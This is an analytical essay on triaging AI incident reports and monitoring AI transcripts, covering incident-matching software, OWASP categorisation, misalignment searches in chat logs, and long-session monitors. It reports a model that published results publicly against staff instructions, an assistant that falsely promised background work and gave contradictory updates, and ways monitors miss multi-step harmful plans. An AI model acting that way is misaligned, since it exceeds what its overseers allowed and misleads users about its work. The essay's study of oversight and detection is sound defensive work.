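When a new report reaches the AI Incident Database, an editor has to decide whether it describes an incident already recorded there. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes software meant to speed this up. The software turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then ranks the known incidents by how close their lists are to the new report's.

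In one incident in the collection, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline reported that 54 Amazon workers needed treatment, and another that 24 went to hospital. The software has to recognize that both headlines describe the same event.

The researchers used a copy of the database from October 2024, with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. On 475 test reports, the best model put the right incident among its top three suggestions 98.2% of the time, missing about nine. A traditional keyword search did so 58.4% of the time. The best model's success rate fell to 77.2% when it had only the titles instead of the full text.

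In another experiment, the researchers added the training reports in chronological order, in five steps, and kept the test reports the same. The top-three rate rose from 92.1% to 95.3% overall, but it fell to 88.3% at the third step, lower than with a third of the data. The researchers conclude that performance improves as the database grows, but an editor relying on the software would need to recheck it after every retraining.

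Every test report belonged to an incident already in the collection. The experiments therefore don't show what happens to the first report of a new incident, which is the one a safety team most needs to notice. The software would still rank the 815 known incidents and suggest the closest. If a busy editor accepted the suggestion, the new incident would be filed under an old one, much as a drug regulator can lose a case by merging two similar reports. Requiring a minimum similarity score might help, but a new incident can closely resemble an old one.

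Russo and colleagues intend the ranking to help editors, and it suits that purpose. Editors would not have to search through hundreds of incidents, but they would still decide whether the event is new.

### Sorting 6,639 incidents into categories

Sorting incidents by type is harder than matching them. OWASP, a non-profit security organization, ranks security risks in software built on language models, mainly by a vote of practitioners. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026), who help lead the project, set out to compare the vote with actual incidents.

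Three open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) each assigned 6,639 incidents to one of 20 categories or marked them "out of scope". Of the incidents, 6,297 came from databases of software vulnerabilities and read like engineering notes. The other 342 came from AIAAIC, a database of AI harms and controversies, and read like news.

The votes divided the incidents into three tiers: "agree" if all three models chose the same category, "split" if only two did, and "disagree" if all three chose differently. The tiers give people a sensible order for checking, starting with the disagreements, but skipping the rest is less safe because models share errors. If all three wrongly marked an incident "out of scope", it would look settled.

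Human checks showed that precision, the share of incidents filed under a category that belonged there, varied widely by category. It was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads, and 13% for weaknesses in the databases that supply models with stored text. In one category the estimate rested on a single check, and the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 78%.

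Some of the confusion came from overlapping categories. If an attacker exposes a model's hidden instructions and then uses them to write a better attack, the incident fits two categories. A deepfake that gets past a content filter fits three. When the researchers classified 46 AI agent incidents that another OWASP group had already labelled, the labels matched only 26% of the time.

All 323 checks made specifically to measure precision covered vulnerability reports. For the news-style reports, Lambros and Wilson did not measure precision, and for 16 of the 20 categories they did not directly measure recall. Their statistical model started from an assumed precision of about 50% and, where recall was unmeasured, an assumed recall of about 1%. These guesses are deliberately cautious, so the true figures could be much higher. But anyone using the same language models to screen news about AI harms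 would have almost no evidence of how many incidents the models miss.

The label "out of scope" also depends on the purpose of the list. The researchers give a biased hiring tool as an example of a real harm that doesn't belong on the list, because it isn't a vulnerability in a language model. A team looking for serious incidents under the EU's law might need that case, so it could not safely reuse exclusions made for a different purpose.

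### Searching conversations for unknown failures

A developer can also search its logs without first listing the failures to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had reasoning models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user became more frustrated or upset, and then judge whether ChatGPT had done something to cause it. The search covered only conversations that users' settings allowed OpenAI to use for improving its models.

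The user's later messages can supply a fact that the assistant lacked. In one conversation, a user asked for a spreadsheet program that would delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, and the assistant wrote code that deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user complained about the lost data. In another conversation, the assistant promised to work in the background and deliver a result later, which it could not do. The judging model noticed that the assistant's progress updates contradicted each other.

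Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. Worsening mood is therefore a useful clue, but a team that read only those conversations could miss most violations. If mood worsened in 10% of conversations, for example, those conversations would contain only about 18% of all violations, and the team would miss the other 82%. Many of the missed violations would be cases in which the user was satisfied with a wrong or harmful answer.

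Sheahan also tested the judging models on a set of real and staged conversations in which problems were more common than in ordinary use. GPT-5 did better than the older o3, which did better than o1, both at finding problems without raising false alarms and at rating their severity as human experts did. Most of the improvement in finding problems came from higher recall. This is good evidence that better models are better at reading transcripts, but because problems were overrepresented, the test set can't be used to estimate how many false alarms the models would raise in everyday use. A screen with 90% recall and 99% specificity has an F1 score of 0.94 when half of the conversations are bad, but only 0.004 when one in 50,000 is.

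### Monitoring long sessions inside a company

Some of the most worrying behaviour occurs when a model works alone for hours or days. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI tested internally before July 2026. Staff told the model to post some results only to an internal chat, but it also followed the project's own instructions and published them on a public website. OpenAI's existing tests had not covered such failures. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on what had happened, and built a monitor that reads the whole session.

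A monitor that judges each action separately can miss a harmful plan whose steps all look acceptable. It can also raise too many false alarms. If it wrongly flags one harmless step in 10,000, it will flag almost 10% of harmless sessions that are 1,000 steps long. To keep that figure at 1%, it could wrongly flag only about one step in 100,000. Judging the session as a whole stops these errors from adding up across steps, but the monitor must then read a very long text, and large inputs have made some models miss relevant abstracts.

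OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than before, and staff judged everything still missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out first. Such an event is minor if severity depends on outcomes, as in the definition of serious side effects, but it might not be if severity depends on what could have happened.

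By October, OpenAI had a system with several stages. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. Activation probes are typically small classifiers that read a model's internal calculations instead of its text. The system covers every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from scored attempts) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI checks it with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and attempts by testers to defeat it.

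Recorded incidents and audits are the right kinds of check, because recorded incidents test for problems the system is known to have faced and audits can reveal new ones. Recall across the whole chain matters most, because losses multiply from stage to stage, as they do in legal document review. If four stages each passed on 95% of the serious cases they received, only 81% would reach a person.

### What carries over from papers and medicines

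Much of the evidence on screening comes from abstracts and case reports, and it applies only partly to AI transcripts. The arithmetic of recall, specificity and prevalence is the same, and many of the same practical failures occur, such as lost answers and text that never reaches the model. The differences mostly make AI transcripts harder to screen.

People conducting a systematic review might learn that 25 of 21,116 records are eligible by reading them all, but nobody can read every transcript of a popular AI system. Serious misconduct may affect one session in a thousand or one in ten million, and a team can't tell which from the number of alarms. The team therefore can't calculate the screen's precision in advance, or know whether a month with few alarms reflects good behaviour or a poor screen.

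There is also no settled reference standard. Review authors can check a paper's full text against written criteria, but with AI systems, even expert rankings and incident records differ on which problems deserve attention. Lambros and Wilson found that the practitioners' ranking and the incident-based ranking agreed only weakly, at 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the uncertainty range included zero. Severity depends at least partly on how it is defined, so two careful teams could read the same transcripts and report different recall.

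A developer could turn SB 53 or the EU's definition into decision cards like those made from Minnesota's hospital reporting rules. The cards would settle whether a known type of event is reportable, but they wouldn't help with misconduct that the rules don't describe.

New categories of AI misbehavior appear often. The OWASP group considered 20 candidate risks for its 2026 list, compared with ten on the 2025 list. OpenAI found its long-running model's failures only after staff had begun to use it. Unknown side effects pose a similar problem in drug safety, but regulators there have a fairly stable vocabulary for symptoms, while people who study AI systems are still naming the behaviors they observe.

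Finally, the screening model may have the same blind spots as the system it checks. In OpenAI's test of judging models, some of the conversations came from GPT-5, which was also the best judge. If a model gives a false answer because it has learned a common misconception, the same model may miss the error when it later screens the transcript. A model from another company might catch it, although models from different companies also share errors. The best protection is evidence from outside the model, such as a user's complaint or a record of which files changed. Unlike a medicine, a monitored system may also affect its own record.

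AI developers can collect more complete records than drug regulators. Doctors report only a fraction of side effects, but a developer can log every session on its own computers. If it keeps the logs, it can go back to them when it learns of a new problem.

### A million transcripts

Suppose a developer screens a million transcripts, 20 of which contain serious misconduct. The screen has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 99%, which would be a good result in most of the tests on abstracts. It finds 18 of the 20 serious cases and misses two. It also flags 1% of the other 999,980 transcripts, or about 10,000. People therefore receive about 10,018 flags, of which about one in 557 is a serious case.

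At ten minutes per transcript, reading all the flags would take about 1,670 hours, or 42 people working for a week. That is 93 hours for each serious case among them. A large company might accept this workload if the cases could lead to deaths or a major break-in. But the reviewers would be looking for something very rare, and if they missed 30% of the cases, as radiologists did with rare cancers, they would find fewer than 13 of the 18.

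The number of flags reveals almost nothing about the number of serious cases:

| Serious cases in a million transcripts | Flags | Serious cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 20 | 10,018 | 2 |
| 200 | 10,178 | 20 |

A tenfold increase in serious misconduct, from 20 cases to 200, would raise the number of flags by less than 2%. A small change in how many harmless sessions the screen flags would hide that increase.

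Missed signals matter when a company compares models by counting flags. OpenAI reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop may well reflect better behaviour, and OpenAI also cites a separate set of alignment tests. But the count could also have halved because the monitor raised fewer false alarms or missed a larger share of the new model's misconduct. To distinguish these explanations, reviewers need to check a sample of each model's flags for false alarms, and plant known cases of misconduct in each model's records to measure how many the monitor misses.

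Reading a random sample of the discards works tolerably well for abstracts but is nearly useless for these transcripts. If people read 3,000 of the 989,982 discarded transcripts and found nothing serious, as many as 990 serious cases could remain, and recall could be below 2%. To rule out three or more misses, and so confirm a recall of 90%, they would have to read about 625,000 transcripts and find no serious cases.

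Lowering the cut-off also adds a lot of reviewing time. If it raised recall to 95% and lowered specificity to 97%, people would see one more serious case and 20,000 more false alarms, which would take about 3,300 hours to read.

A second model could read the flags before people do. Suppose it also recognizes 90% of serious cases, independently of the first. Its specificity will probably be lower on these transcripts than on ordinary ones, because they have already misled one model, so the table shows two possibilities:

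| Who reads the flags | Transcripts for people | Reading time | Serious cases that reach people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read every flag | 10,018 | 1,670 hours | 18 |
| Second model with 90% specificity, then people | 1,016 | 169 hours | 16.2 |
| Second model with 99% specificity, then people | 116 | 19 hours | 16.2 |

At 90% specificity, the second model saves about 1,500 hours and discards 1.8 serious cases on average. If it only sorts the flags, people can read the same 1,016 first and still return to the rest, including those 1.8 cases. For a very large stream, some automatic discarding is probably unavoidable, but it makes sense to delay it until the team has read the most promising flags and tested the lower-ranked ones.

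### A design for AI incident triage

The example suggests a system that discards as little as possible and uses known cases, rather than random samples, to measure how much it misses. Some of the steps below have more support than others, and "tested elsewhere" does not mean that a step has worked on a developer's full logs.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Log every session, keep the logs as long as privacy rules allow, and record which sessions no monitor read | Only argued | A screen can't flag what it never receives |
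| Suggest matches to known incidents, but let a person decide whether an event is new | Tested elsewhere, except for new incidents | News reports in the AI Incident Database |
| Compare each session with written lists of deciding facts, and allow the answer "uncertain" | Tested elsewhere | Invented hospital events under Minnesota's rules |
| Use a second model to sort the flags, not to delete them | Tested elsewhere | Ranking of research abstracts |
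| Have people record their judgement before they see the model's | Only argued | Experts sometimes abandon correct answers after seeing an AI's |
| Plant known cases and follow them through to the human decision | Tested elsewhere | Document review in lawsuits and visual search experiments |
| Collect reports from staff and users separately from the monitor | Only argued | A different source may notice what the model overlooks |
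| Search the stored sessions again when a new kind of misconduct appears | Only argued | Old logs may contain earlier cases |

Planting cases is the most important step, because confirming a recall of 95% takes 59 known cases no matter how rare serious misconduct is. Testing five kinds of misconduct would take 295 planted transcripts, and reviewers could read the ones the screen flags in about 50 hours or less. Random sampling would require hundreds of thousands of transcripts to show the same thing.

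However, a developer with only a handful of known incidents can't draw 59 cases at random and will have to write most of them. As in drug safety, the written cases may be too easy to recognize, especially if a model similar to the screening model wrote them. Cases based on real incidents, with the obvious clues removed, would make a harder test.

Separate reports from staff and users can help catch misconduct that nobody thought to plant. If they revealed half of the serious cases, whether or not the screen had flagged them, they would on average recover one of the two misses in the example. They would also provide real cases for testing the screen. Recall estimated from those cases would still be too high if people mainly noticed obvious misconduct, which the screen probably catches too.

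Speed matters more here than in most literature reviews because an agent may finish its task, or do more damage, before anyone reads the flag. OpenAI's monitor for long sessions can pause the model and ask the user to look, and the user can let it continue after a false alarm. At 99% specificity, pausing on every flag would interrupt about 10,000 of every million harmless sessions. OpenAI made its first version cautious and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions. A developer could pause only on the highest scores and put the other flags in the queue, though the right threshold depends on what the agent has permission to do. An agent that can delete data or send messages outside the company justifies more interruptions than one that only drafts text.

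When reviewers confirm a new kind of misconduct, the team can describe it precisely and search the old logs for that behaviour alone. A narrow search may raise far fewer false alarms than a general one. With a specificity of 99.99%, for example, a search of a million stored transcripts would add about 100 false alarms, or 17 hours of reading, and it might find cases that occurred before the first confirmed one.
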